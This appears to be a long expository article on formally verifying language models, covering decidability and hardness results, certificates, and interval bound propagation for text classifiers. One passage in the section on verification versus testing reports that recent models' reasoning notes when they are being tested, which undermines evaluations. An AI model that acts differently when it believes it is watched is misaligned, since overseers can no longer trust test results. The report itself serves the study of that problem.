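# Verifying properties of language models: what can be proved, and how

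## What it means to verify a language model

A language model is a program that continues a text one fragment at a time by estimating which fragment comes next. Verifying a model means showing that it has a stated property, either for every case in a stated set or with a stated probability and confidence. Engineers already verify computer chips, software and network protocols, but researchers have only recently applied these methods to neural networks, according to *NLP Verification*, a survey of the work on language by Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024). Most of what developers know about their models still comes from tests, in which they try a sample of questions and count the failures, whereas verification aims to cover the untried questions too.

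Verifying a language model is hard for two reasons. First, the models are very large, so methods that work on small networks take too long or become too imprecise. Second, much of what people want from a model's language, such as honesty, has no formal definition, and nothing exact can be proved about it until someone supplies one.

### From tokens to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often with around a hundred thousand entries. The model replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it inside the network. Layers of arithmetic then transform these vectors using the weights, which are numbers (billions of them in a large model) that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. The output is the next-token distribution, a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. This whole computation is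 called a forward pass, and *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) measures how much computation a verification takes by counting forward passes.

To write a reply, the surrounding software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product. For a prompt $p$ and a reply $s$ made of the tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$,

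$$\mu_p(s)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i\mid p,\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

If the three tokens of a short reply have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 when their turns come, the model writes that reply 18% of the time. (Wadhwa and colleagues use the model's raw distributions. Many services sharpen or flatten the distribution before drawing from it, with a setting called temperature, and this changes every such product.)

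A text classifier also starts from embeddings, but it computes a score for each label in a short, fixed list and outputs the label with the highest score. Casadio and colleagues studied classifiers that decide whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is human, a question that several legislative proposals would require chatbots to answer truthfully. Rounding aside, a classifier gives the same sentence the same label every time, so a claim about it can be simply true or false, such as the claim that every sentence in a given set gets a particular label. A generative model gives at least a tiny probability to practically any string of tokens, so it almost always can write something harmful, and the claims worth proving are mostly about how likely it is to do so.

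### The five parts of a claim

Researchers who verify neural networks write a specification as a pair of conditions, one on the input and one on the output. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), these are $\Phi$ and $\Psi$, and the problem is to determine whether $\Psi(N(x))$ holds for every input $x$ that satisfies $\Phi$, where $N$ is the network. For language models, such a pair does not specify enough. To understand what a team has proved, a reader needs to know the object verified, the domain, the property, the test that decides the property, and the strength of the guarantee.

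The object being verified can be the weights alone, some part of a model, or a whole system with its filters and instructions. The choice determines who can rely on the result. Wadhwa and colleagues verify the weights, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its developer's filters. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, certify a system of two models. A general model generates a reply, a small guide model trained only on the permitted subject assigns the reply a probability, and the system discards the reply if that probability is too low compared with the general model's. The guarantee doesn't hold without the guide model. Even the same weights can give different results depending on how the arithmetic is done. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that verifiers analyze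 a network computed in exact real numbers, while the network in use runs on rounded ones, where $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ equals 0 or 1 depending on the order of the operations.

The domain is the declared set or distribution of inputs. It may be a single prompt, which is the basic case for Wadhwa and colleagues, or a region around the embedding of one sentence, which is the usual choice for classifiers. Most points in such a region correspond to no sentence, a problem called the embedding gap. Emde and colleagues use the set of all token strings. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a probability distribution over prompts, because a model that accepts about 2,000 tokens has roughly $10^{10000}$ possible inputs, too many to check one by one.

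The property is what must be true of the output, and the test is the procedure used to decide whether a given output has that property. In arithmetic, the test passes exactly the outputs that have the property. For "does not leak private data", the test may be a search for known e-mail addresses, which would pass a reply that leaks an address by spelling it out in words. Researchers call a test an oracle when it is fixed, decidable and applied to the finished response.

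The strength of a claim is easy to misread because the claim can involve two unrelated probabilities. One is the chance that the model writes a forbidden reply, and the other is the chance that the certificate (the guarantee issued for one model, property and domain) is wrong. Wadhwa and colleagues compute bounds on the first probability that hold with certainty. Chaudhary and colleagues draw samples and use the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard statistical procedure from 1934, to turn the number of successes into an interval for the true success rate. If all fifty of fifty independent trials succeed, the true rate is about 93% or higher, with 95% confidence. The remaining 5% is the chance allowed for the method to produce an interval that misses the true rate, not the rate at which the model misbehaves.

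### Soundness, completeness and "unknown"

The verifier is the program that tries to establish the property, and it can answer yes, no or unknown. A verifier is sound if whatever it certifies is true, and complete if it never answers unknown. It is easy to achieve either one alone. A program that always answers unknown is sound because it never certifies anything. A program that searches for a counterexample for a minute, and answers yes if it finds none, is complete, but it will sometimes certify something false.

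Usage varies a little between authors. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. If the verifier is also sound, the difference hardly matters, because any other answer then means that the property fails. Readers are more likely to be misled by the survey by Casadio and colleagues, where "true" means that some input leads to the target output, which is often the bad outcome.

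Because of undecidability, no analysis of computer programs in general can be both sound and complete. An analysis of a fixed-size network often can be both, but it may be very slow. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-complete for the most popular architectures and properties, and that networks of more than a few million neurons remain a challenge in practice. The known exact methods for NP-complete problems can take extremely long. Incomplete verifiers run faster because they compute only rough bounds on the values inside the network. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), they lose so much precision on deep networks that they have difficulty confirming robustness. An "unknown" result is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong with the model.

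Among the language studies that Casadio and colleagues tabulate, methods with stronger guarantees were used on smaller networks. Only their own study used a complete verifier, on networks of about ten thousand parameters. Incomplete methods with guarantees that are certain reached about a million parameters, and methods with guarantees that are only probable reached about a billion.

Certificates can also be local or global. A local claim is that every input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a reference point gets the same answer. A global claim covers the whole input space. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats it as a relation between several runs of the network, whereas a local claim concerns one run at a time. A global claim cannot be that neighbouring inputs always share a label, because any classifier that uses two labels has inputs on either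 side of the border between them that are arbitrarily close together.

A common compromise is to try to verify many local regions and report the percentage that passed. Casadio and colleagues call this the verification success rate and state that it gives no guarantee about the entire space. The regions may contain very few of the sentences that people type, so a rate of 90% does not mean the classifier is safe on 90% of sentences.

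### Properties that could be checked

The table states eight properties in a form one could try to prove. Here $x$ is an input, $y$ a reply, $f(x)$ the answer to $x$, and $L(y\mid x)$ the probability that the model replies $y$ to $x$.

| Property | Logical form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged answer under rewording (robustness) | For every $x'$ in the set of allowed rewordings of $x$: $f(x')=f(x)$ | "Are you a robot?" and "Aren't you a chatbot?" get the same label |
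| Correctness on a finite task | For every $x$ in a finite set $X$: $f(x)$ is the right answer | The right sum for each of the million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999 |
| Limit on the probability of a forbidden output | For a given $x$: the total of $L(y\mid x)$ over all forbidden $y$ is at most $\delta$ | The reply to one prompt contains a customer's address at most once in 10,000 draws |
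| Valid format | For every $y$ with $L(y\mid x)>0$: $y$ obeys the grammar $G$ | Every reply is well-formed JSON, a common data format |
| Staying on topic | For every $x$ and every forbidden $y$: $L(y\mid x)\le\varepsilon$ | No prompt gets a health chatbot to write a listed piece of tax-fraud advice with probability above one in a billion |
| Factual support | For every statement $c$ in $y$: the evidence $E$ supports $c$ | Each sentence of a summary follows from the document |
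| Equal treatment of paired inputs | For pairs $(x,x')$ drawn from a distribution: the replies show no disparity, with probability at least $1-\delta$ | Two requests for career advice, identical except for "man" and "woman", get equivalent replies |
| Proof of which model ran | There is a run of the committed model that takes $x$ to $y$ | A provider shows that the advertised model, and no cheaper one, wrote the reply |

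The logical form of a property determines which methods apply. Testing for equal treatment, for example, requires comparing replies. Chaudhary and colleagues built their specification around sets of prompts that differ only in a word for a demographic group. They leave out questions to which the group is relevant, such as how to prepare for becoming a parent, because different answers are acceptable there.

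Small differences in form can also change what a number means. The one-in-a-billion figure for staying on topic follows an example from Emde and colleagues, in which a service handles ten requests a second and its operator would tolerate one off-topic reply a year. The service receives about 315 million requests a year, so the tolerance is about $10^{-9}$ per request. But their definition limits the probability of each forbidden reply separately. With a thousand forbidden replies, the limits add up to one in a million, which would allow up to about three hundred off-topic replies a year at the same traffic. Emde and colleagues present a bound on the summed probability as the one we would want, but drop it because the forbidden set is far too large to sum over and too hard to describe precisely.

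Unlike the others, proof of which model ran has no bearing on whether the reply is any good. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists ways a provider could save money without the customer noticing: a smaller model at busy times, coarser number formats, a shortened context, or a cached answer to a similar question. Song's scheme proves that the provider holds a record of a computation that matches a published commitment to the model, and that the share of the computation outside tolerance is below a threshold. At the default threshold of 0.5, a provider could skip just under half of the committed work on every reply and still pass. Song chose this threshold because the realistic ways of cheating affect a large share of the computation (sending a request to a cheaper model changes all of it). Lowering it to 0.1 would raise the number of sampled checks from 315 to 2,073.

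### Proofs about a substitute

Honesty and harmlessness are missing from the table because neither has an agreed formal definition. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge this for harmfulness and conclude that their guarantees are relative to the oracle they choose. They take their oracles from existing benchmarks and allow anything from a string match to a second language model as judge, as long as it runs deterministically. If the oracle is a toxicity classifier, a proof establishes how often the model writes text that the classifier flags. If the classifier misses a certain kind of insult, the proof is still valid but does not cover those insults.

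Other properties in the table also depend on substitutes, though less visibly. Chaudhary and colleagues let the user choose the bias detector, since notions of bias differ between fields. Emde and colleagues cannot list every off-topic reply, so they use a finite dataset in place of the forbidden set. *Grading the Graders* (2026) argues that complete checking is achievable only for properties with a decidable core, such as mathematics or syntax, and that fact-checking against the open world has no such core. For factual support, a checker can compare a sentence with a document that someone has chosen to trust, but the document may be wrong.

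It is unclear what a substitute for honesty should measure. An honest person says what they believe, and researchers have no agreed way to establish what a language model believes, or whether the word applies. They can, however, study a narrow part of honesty, such as the duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine. For this duty, Casadio and colleagues took a dataset of 6,800 variations on "Are you a robot?", of which 2,720 call for disclosure, 3,400 do not and 680 are unclear. As a precaution, they merged the unclear questions with those that call for disclosure. They then tried to prove that a classifier gives the same label throughout regions around the embedded questions. These decisions are sensible, but a proof about regions of vectors is far from showing that a chatbot complies with the proposed laws, which forbid misleading people about its identity. The proof doesn't cover what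 the chatbot writes after the classifier has recognised the question.

### Verification and testing

Developers usually assess a model with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, and with red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour. Chaudhary and colleagues object that a benchmark covers few cases, that its questions may have leaked into the training data, and that its score guarantees nothing about other inputs. A successful red-teaming attack proves that a failure exists but doesn't measure how common it is. Wadhwa and colleagues add that evaluations based on sampling are random, so two runs of the same evaluation can reach different verdicts. Small samples also usually miss rare failures. If a model gives a harmful reply to a prompt once in 10,000 times, a hundred samples will miss it 99% of the time, but a service that receives the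 prompt a million times a day will produce about a hundred harmful replies in that day.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) calls a test suite for computer programs an unsound verifier, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Sampling can still be part of verification. The certificates of Chaudhary and colleagues rest on samples, and they count as verification because the team declares the distribution, draws from it independently and states the confidence. A benchmark of hand-picked questions is not drawn from such a distribution, so a score of 95% describes the model's performance on those questions only.

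Tests have advantages that the kinds of proof described here mostly lack. They work for any property that a person can judge, they can be run on the complete, full-size product, and one confirmed failure refutes a universal claim. But test results have become a less reliable guide to how models behave in use, because recent models' reasoning sometimes includes statements that they are being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found such statements much more often in Anthropic's newer models than in its Mythos 5, so they could not confidently attribute the newer models' better conduct to better alignment.

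## What theory says can be decided

Some properties cannot have a verifier, and others have one that would take too long to run. Mathematicians can often prove which is the case before anyone writes the program. A problem is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance of it correctly in finitely many steps, but decidable problems differ enormously in the time and memory they need.

### Why small networks are already hard

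The best-studied case is a network of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z).$$

The unit is linear on either side of zero. If the side were fixed for every unit, a verifier could replace the whole network with linear equations and inequalities, and a standard solver could quickly determine whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output. But the side depends on the input, so the verifier has to consider both sides of each unit, which gives up to $2^n$ cases for $n$ units.

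Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, stated that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed solution is quick to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the proof. Their version makes the doubling argument exact. Once a side is chosen for every ReLU, only a linear problem remains, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed cap.

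Verification is hard because a network can encode 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which one looks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of the form "this or that or the other". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2-x_3)$ equals 1 when at least one of the three holds and 0 when none does. Adding up these values over all clauses gives the number of satisfied clauses, and a few extra units keep the inputs at 0 or 1. A fast verifier could determine whether this total can reach the number of clauses. It would then solve 3SAT, for which nobody knows a fast method. Sälzer and Lange show that a network with a single hidden layer and a single output is enough.

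Having few inputs makes a ReLU network only somewhat easier to verify. The obvious way to decide whether the network's output is ever positive is enumeration, which has the number of inputs in the exponent of its running time. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that this method is essentially optimal under a common assumption about the difficulty of 3SAT.

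### Transformers

Language models are transformers, in which a mechanism called attention lets each position in a text take a weighted average of information from other positions. A ReLU network has a fixed number of inputs, but a transformer can in theory accept texts of any length, so there may be no finite list of cases to check.

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied encoders, here transformers that read a finished text and accept or reject it. They asked whether an algorithm can determine, for any given encoder, whether it accepts at least one text. Most verification problems include this one, because proving that no text leads to a bad output requires determining whether any text does. The answer depends on how the encoder represents numbers and on whether the texts have a maximum length.

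| Setting | Decidable? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact numbers, texts of any length | No | |
| Precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length | No | |
| Texts of at most $n$ tokens | Yes | NP-complete if $n$ is given as a row of $n$ strokes, NEXPTIME-complete if it is given in binary |
| Fixed number of bits, position signal that repeats | Yes | In NEXPTIME |
| Fixed number of bits, any position signal | Yes | NEXPTIME-hard |

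NEXPTIME is the exponential counterpart of NP, so even checking a proposed solution can take time exponential in the size of the problem. The two hardness results for bounded texts apply to classes of transformers at least as expressive as the one in the first row.

The undecidability proof uses tilings. Given a set of tile types and rules about which tiles may touch, no algorithm can determine in general whether a tiling exists that runs from a given first tile to a given last one. Sälzer and colleagues write a tiling as a text, row after row, and build a four-layer transformer that looks up each tile's neighbours and accepts the text only if every rule holds. The transformer accepts some text exactly when a tiling exists, so a verifier that worked for all transformers would also solve the tiling problem. If the transformer computes with a fixed number of bits, it can distinguish only finitely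 many situations. Any very long accepted text can then be cut down to a length at most exponential in the size of the network and still be accepted, so the search is finite.

In that proof, attention goes only to the positions with the highest score. Real models use softmax, a smooth weighting, and the team left that case open. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that the problem is undecidable for softmax transformers with just two attention layers and no information about position. These transformers can check polynomial equations whose variables are the counts of different tokens, and no algorithm can determine in general whether such an equation has a solution in whole numbers.

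Fixed precision restores decidability, but the shortest accepted text can still be extremely long. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied networks in which each position attends to exactly one other. They construct such networks with size polynomial in $n$ whose shortest accepted text has at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols. They also prove that the decision problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require memory exponential in the size of the network. These networks can express more than fixed-precision softmax transformers, so the result does not automatically apply to softmax transformers. For the softmax case, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) show in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that the shortest accepted text is at most exponentially long. Even so, a one-layer network with 32-bit numbers can reject every text that contains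 fewer than about four billion copies of the letter a, and accept the rest.

### Finite but out of reach

A deployed model has a maximum context length and a fixed number of bits, so questions about it are decidable in principle: one could run it on every possible input. (If its written reasoning had no length limit, the model could carry out any computation at all, as Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, prove for a suitable encoding of positions, and undecidability would return.) But finiteness is little help. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible outputs of 20 tokens is

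$$50{,}000^{20}\approx 10^{94}.$$

A computer that checked $10^{18}$ outputs per second would need about $3\times10^{68}$ years to check every possible output of 20 tokens, which is roughly one sentence. Exact methods for a single prompt therefore follow only the likely outputs and bound the total probability of the rest.

### Properties of programs

Another limit comes from the property being verified. Suppose a model writes a program and a verifier has to check what the program does. By Rice's theorem of 1953, every property of programs' behaviour is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies this to software agents, with "stays within its refund limit" as an example. For any program $P$ that issues no refunds, one can write a new program that runs $P$ and then refunds more than the limit. The new program breaks the limit exactly when $P$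 finishes. A verifier that always gave the right answer could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

The theorem concerns a program's behaviour, not its text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes this point, then objects that safety is a matter of behaviour. The distinction is still useful because a verifier of generated code can check something decidable instead. It can accept only programs that send every refund through one trusted function, which keeps the running total and blocks any refund that would exceed the limit. This check is sound, but it is incomplete because it rejects some harmless programs. The verifier can also run the program for a fixed number of steps on a fixed input, although that leaves later steps and other inputs unexamined. Or it can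 require a proof along with the code, since checking a given proof against fixed rules is decidable, as *Grading the Graders* notes.

A property that is undecidable in general can still be easy to decide for many individual programs. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested language models on whether programs from an annual software-verification competition terminate. The best models predicted termination almost as accurately as specialised analysis tools, but they were much worse at producing valid proofs. A prediction without a proof may be useful to a programmer, but it does not establish whether the program terminates.

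### Checking C-RASP programs

Some researchers avoid the weights altogether and verify a short program that computes a function a transformer can express. They write it in C-RASP, a small language whose rules count how often a condition has held so far in a text, and then compare and combine the counts. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, give a program that recognises correctly nested brackets. With $\#$ for "the number of positions so far at which", it amounts to

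$$
\begin{aligned}
A &:= \#(\text{opening bracket}), & B &:= \#(\text{closing bracket}),\\
V &:= (A<B), & D &:= (\#V=0)\wedge(A=B).
\end{aligned}
$$

The program accepts a text if $D$ is true at the last position. In the text "][", the two counts are equal at the end, but $V$ was true after the first symbol, so the program rejects it.

According to Yang and colleagues, C-RASP programs recognise exactly the same sets of texts as transformers that round numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves, for an idealised learner, that transformers trained on short texts will handle longer ones correctly if C-RASP can express the task. The experiments in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) fit this result. Trained transformers handled longer texts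 on the tasks that C-RASP can express and failed on the others.

Although C-RASP is a simple language, Yang and colleagues show that whether a program accepts at least one text is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine this for every C-RASP program. The proof encodes equations as texts. To express $x\cdot y=z$, for example, a text starts with $n$ copies of the symbol x, followed by $m$ blocks that each contain one y and $n$ copies of z. The number of z's is then the number of x's times the number of y's, and a C-RASP program can check that the blocks have the right sizes.

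Jiang and colleagues nevertheless built a verifier that works on many small programs. It translates C-RASP into Lustre, a language for embedded control software that already has good verification tools. Each count becomes a variable that increases by one whenever its condition holds. Kind2, a model checker (a program that tries to prove a condition for every possible run of a system), then searches for a proof or a counterexample. The verifier can show that two programs accept the same texts, that one accepts only texts the other accepts, or that a program accepts every text. A proof covers texts of every length, but the search is not guaranteed to finish.

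The team tested the verifier on 18 small artificial languages, such as correctly nested brackets or texts in which every a precedes every b. A search procedure made random edits to a program, Kind2 checked promising candidates against a reference program, and each counterexample went back into the search. Within a 300-second limit, the procedure found a program provably equivalent to the reference in 15 of the 18 cases, and Kind2 took between 10 and 91 seconds in each. In a harder task, which combined labelled examples with a partial specification, the procedure succeeded in 11.

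None of these programs came from a trained network. The team also trained ordinary transformers on similar tasks. One, trained to recognise whether a text has at least as many a's as b's, was 100% accurate on texts of up to 50 symbols but 97.7% accurate on texts of 101 to 150. The C-RASP program for this task is right at every length, so a proof of its correctness would be false of the transformer. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start from the weights instead. They rewrite a small trained transformer as a program, then intervene on its parts to find a small portion that is enough for the task. This often recovered simple programs from transformers that handled longer texts well. But a proof about such a program would apply to the network only where the two agree, and that agreement would also have to be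 proved.

### From the worst case to a particular model

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites several of these hardness results to support its claim that alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, has no general solution. It acknowledges that they are worst-case results, which is a serious limitation. A hardness theorem describes how the computation required grows across an infinite family of networks, including ones designed to encode tilings or logic puzzles, so it doesn't imply that any particular trained network is hard to verify.

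Tests on small networks show how large the difference can be. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs and so up to $2^{300}$ (about $2\times10^{90}$) cases, but fixing the side of about 10% of the ReLUs often determined all the others. One property concerned the score of the "clear of conflict" advisory when another aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, using about 1.5 million case splits and 110 hours of computing in total, and ran out of time on the other four.

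This is weak evidence about language models, because those networks had five inputs each. Bergsträßer and colleagues write that practical verification of transformers remains largely out of reach. Choosing a simpler architecture does not easily avoid the problem, since Sälzer and Lange stress that practical networks easily meet the conditions for NP-hardness. Verifying networks with less computation will probably require using regularities that training leaves in the weights. Researchers have found such regularities in very small models by reverse engineering them. Bergsträßer and colleagues also suggest that networks that cannot encode enormous counters may be easier to verify, because their hardness proof requires networks that can.

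The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has turned the hope for structure into a conjecture. *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's remark that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. The paper applies this idea to reversible circuits, which turn strings of bits into other strings without losing information. A random circuit almost always has some input ending in a long run of zeros whose output also ends in a long run of zeros. Having no such input would be a striking coincidence. The conjecture is that every circuit with this property has a short explanation that a fast algorithm can check, while for 99% of random circuits no explanation would pass. Even if the conjecture is true, there may be no quick way to find the explanations. The checking algorithm could also accept an explanation for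 a few circuits that lack the property, so it would not be a sound verifier. In *Competing with sampling*, the group expects its methods for estimating a network's average behaviour to do much better on trained networks than any worst-case bound it can prove.

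## Proofs that rewording does not change a classifier's answer

Most proofs about text classifiers come from incomplete verifiers, which are fast but sometimes return "unknown". They usually prove robustness to a stated list of changes, such as replacing words with synonyms. Trying every variant is rarely practical. If each word of a 30-word sentence has four synonyms, there are $5^{30}$ variants, or about $10^{21}$. Bound propagation covers all of them at once by computing limits, layer by layer, on the values the network can take.

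### From synonyms to a box

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives each position $i$ of a sentence $x$ a set $S(x,i)$ containing the original word and its permitted replacements. The domain is every sentence formed by taking one word from each set. For the film reviews in the experiments, the median number of such sentences was $10^{31}$ and the largest was $10^{271}$.

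Jia and colleagues adapted their sets of substitutes from earlier work on attacks. A word's candidates are at most its eight nearest neighbours in a vector space designed to keep antonyms apart, and a language model removes those that fit the sentence badly. Giving all neighbouring words the same embedding would ensure that swapping them had no effect, but the neighbourhoods overlap and form chains. The team found that 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary would share one embedding, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

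The verifier works with embeddings instead of words. If $\phi(w)_j$ is coordinate $j$ of the embedding of word $w$, the limits at position $i$ are

$$\ell_{ij}=\min_{w\in S(x,i)}\phi(w)_j,\qquad u_{ij}=\max_{w\in S(x,i)}\phi(w)_j.$$

These limits define the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains all the permitted words. For example, if embeddings had two coordinates, and a word and its two synonyms had the embeddings (0.8, 0), (0.7, 0.2) and (1.0, −0.1), the box would be $x_1\in[0.7,1.0]$ and $x_2\in[-0.1,0.2]$. Most points in the box correspond to no word, which is the embedding gap again. A proof that the classifier's answer stays the same throughout the box still covers the three words, but if the answer changes somewhere in the box, it may do so only at points that are not one of those words.

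### Passing the box through the network

Interval bound propagation, the simplest form of the method, needs one rule for each operation in the network. A linear layer computes $Wx+b$. To find its smallest possible output, the verifier multiplies the positive weights by the lower limits and the negative weights by the upper limits. With $W^+$ and $W^-$ for the positive and negative parts of $W$, the new limits are

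$$\ell' = W^+\ell + W^-u + b,\qquad u' = W^+u + W^-\ell + b.$$

A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so its rule is to apply the ReLU to both limits.

Consider a small network that computes the score

$$s=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-c$$

and labels the text positive if $s>0$. For the box above, the linear rule gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
x_1+x_2&\in[0.7-0.1,\;1.0+0.2]=[0.6,\,1.2],\\
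x_1-x_2&\in[0.7-0.2,\;1.0+0.1]=[0.5,\,1.1].
\end{aligned}
$$

Both intervals are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and their sum lies in $[1.1, 2.3]$. If $c=1.0$, the score is at least 0.1, so the verifier certifies the label. If $c=1.2$, the score's lower bound is −0.1, so the verifier returns "unknown".

In fact the label is safe in both cases. Both ReLU inputs are positive throughout the box, so $x_2$ cancels and the score is $2x_1-c$. Its true minimum is 0.4 when $c=1.0$ and 0.2 when $c=1.2$. The interval bound is lower because it combines the first ReLU's minimum, which occurs at $x_2=-0.1$, with the second's, which occurs at $x_2=0.2$. Intervals do not record that both ReLUs depend on the same input, and the resulting errors accumulate in a deep network.

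The method is sound because the interval at each step contains every value that can occur there, so the final interval does too. This assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding in real computers can break the guarantee. The method also takes little computation, about as much as two forward passes, one for the lower limits and one for the upper.

### The first certified text classifiers

Two teams applied this method to language in 2019. Jia and colleagues certified classifiers that decide whether an IMDB film review is positive, and others that decide whether one sentence from the SNLI dataset follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They also attacked the classifiers with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines versions of a text in search of one that changes the label. The table gives the percentage of test examples that a classifier still labelled correctly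 under attack, and the percentage for which the team proved that every permitted variant gets the correct label.

| Task and network | Training | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| IMDB, convolutional | With random substitutions added | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| IMDB, convolutional | Against the bounds | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| SNLI, bag of words | Ordinary | 40.5 | 2.3 |
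| SNLI, bag of words | With random substitutions added | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| SNLI, bag of words | Against the bounds | 75.0 | 72.7 |

The true percentage lies between the last two columns, because an attack may fail to find a rewording that changes the label, and the bounds may be too loose to prove that none exists. For the IMDB network trained against the bounds, the two columns are nearly equal. The ordinary network was fragile. Replacing "found" with "discovered" in "I've finally found a movie worse than..." changed its answer from negative to positive.

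Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, considered both synonyms and typing errors in which a character is replaced by one of its neighbours on the keyboard. They limited the number of changes to a budget $\delta$. They took the embedding $x_0$ of the sentence and the embedding $p_m$ of each version with a single change, and multiplied each change by the budget to get the points $x_0+\delta(p_m-x_0)$. A sentence with exactly $\delta$ changes is the average of $\delta$ of these points, so the convex hull of the points and $x_0$ contains every sentence within the budget. They used this shape rather than a box because a box would also cover sentences in which every word has changed.

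With such small budgets, the team could also check every variant. For sentences from film reviews with up to three typing errors, this took up to 1,436,026 forward passes per sentence. The check showed that attacks can miss many errors. A network trained on adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to fool it, was correct on 74.9% of sentences under attack but on only 25.8% when the team tried every variant. For example, the attack did not find that changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" made the network wrongly classify the sentence as positive. The network trained against the bounds scored 73.1% on both measures.

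For synonyms, no sentence had more than 5,136 variants, and the advantage of certified training was much smaller, at 76.5% against 74.6% in the exhaustive check. It seems to help most when there are too many variants for an attack to search well.

### Why the networks needed special training

Bound propagation can in principle verify any network built from operations it has rules for, but it certifies almost nothing on ordinary networks. Jia and colleagues trained one SNLI classifier with random substitutions. It was correct on 70.8% of examples under attack, yet they could certify only 1.4%. The attack may have missed some failures, but loose bounds probably account for most of a gap that wide.

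Both teams therefore made the bound part of the training objective. For each example, Jia and colleagues minimised

$$(1-\kappa)\cdot\text{loss on the original text}+\kappa\cdot\text{upper bound on the loss over all variants},$$

where the loss measures how wrong the network is and $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The upper bound comes from the same interval rules. It varies smoothly enough with the weights that the usual training methods can reduce it.

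The network $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-c$ gives the same score as the small network above at every point of the box, but its interval bound is exact, so the verifier certifies the label for $c=1.2$ as well. Training against the bound favours this network because it is easier to verify, whereas ordinary training gives no reason to prefer either one.

Training can also make the box smaller. Jia and colleagues added a trainable layer after the fixed word vectors so that training could move synonyms into a tighter box. Without this layer, no convolutional network was certified on more than 52.2% of the development examples. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues switched to word vectors that others had adjusted to bring synonyms together, and the share of examples they could verify rose by up to 33.2%, even with ordinary training.

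Making a classifier robust in this way lowers its ordinary accuracy, the percentage of unaltered texts it labels correctly. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. In Huang, Stanforth and colleagues' experiments, it fell from 79.8% to 74.2% with robustness to typing errors and from 84.8% to 81.7% with robustness to synonyms. Jia and colleagues' IMDB network labelled only 86% of its own training examples correctly, and making it deeper or wider did not help, so it was not simply memorising them. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might recover some of the lost accuracy.

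Training took two to four times as long per pass through the data, but computing 1,000 certificates took five seconds, while the attack on the same reviews took over three hours. A service could therefore check each text as it arrives. It wouldn't need the correct label, because a certificate only has to show that rewording cannot change the classifier's answer.

### Why attention loosens the bounds

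The networks of 2019 were shallow, and none was a transformer. In a transformer's attention layer, each position has three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The layer multiplies the query of one position by the keys of all the others to get scores, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and averages the values using those weights.

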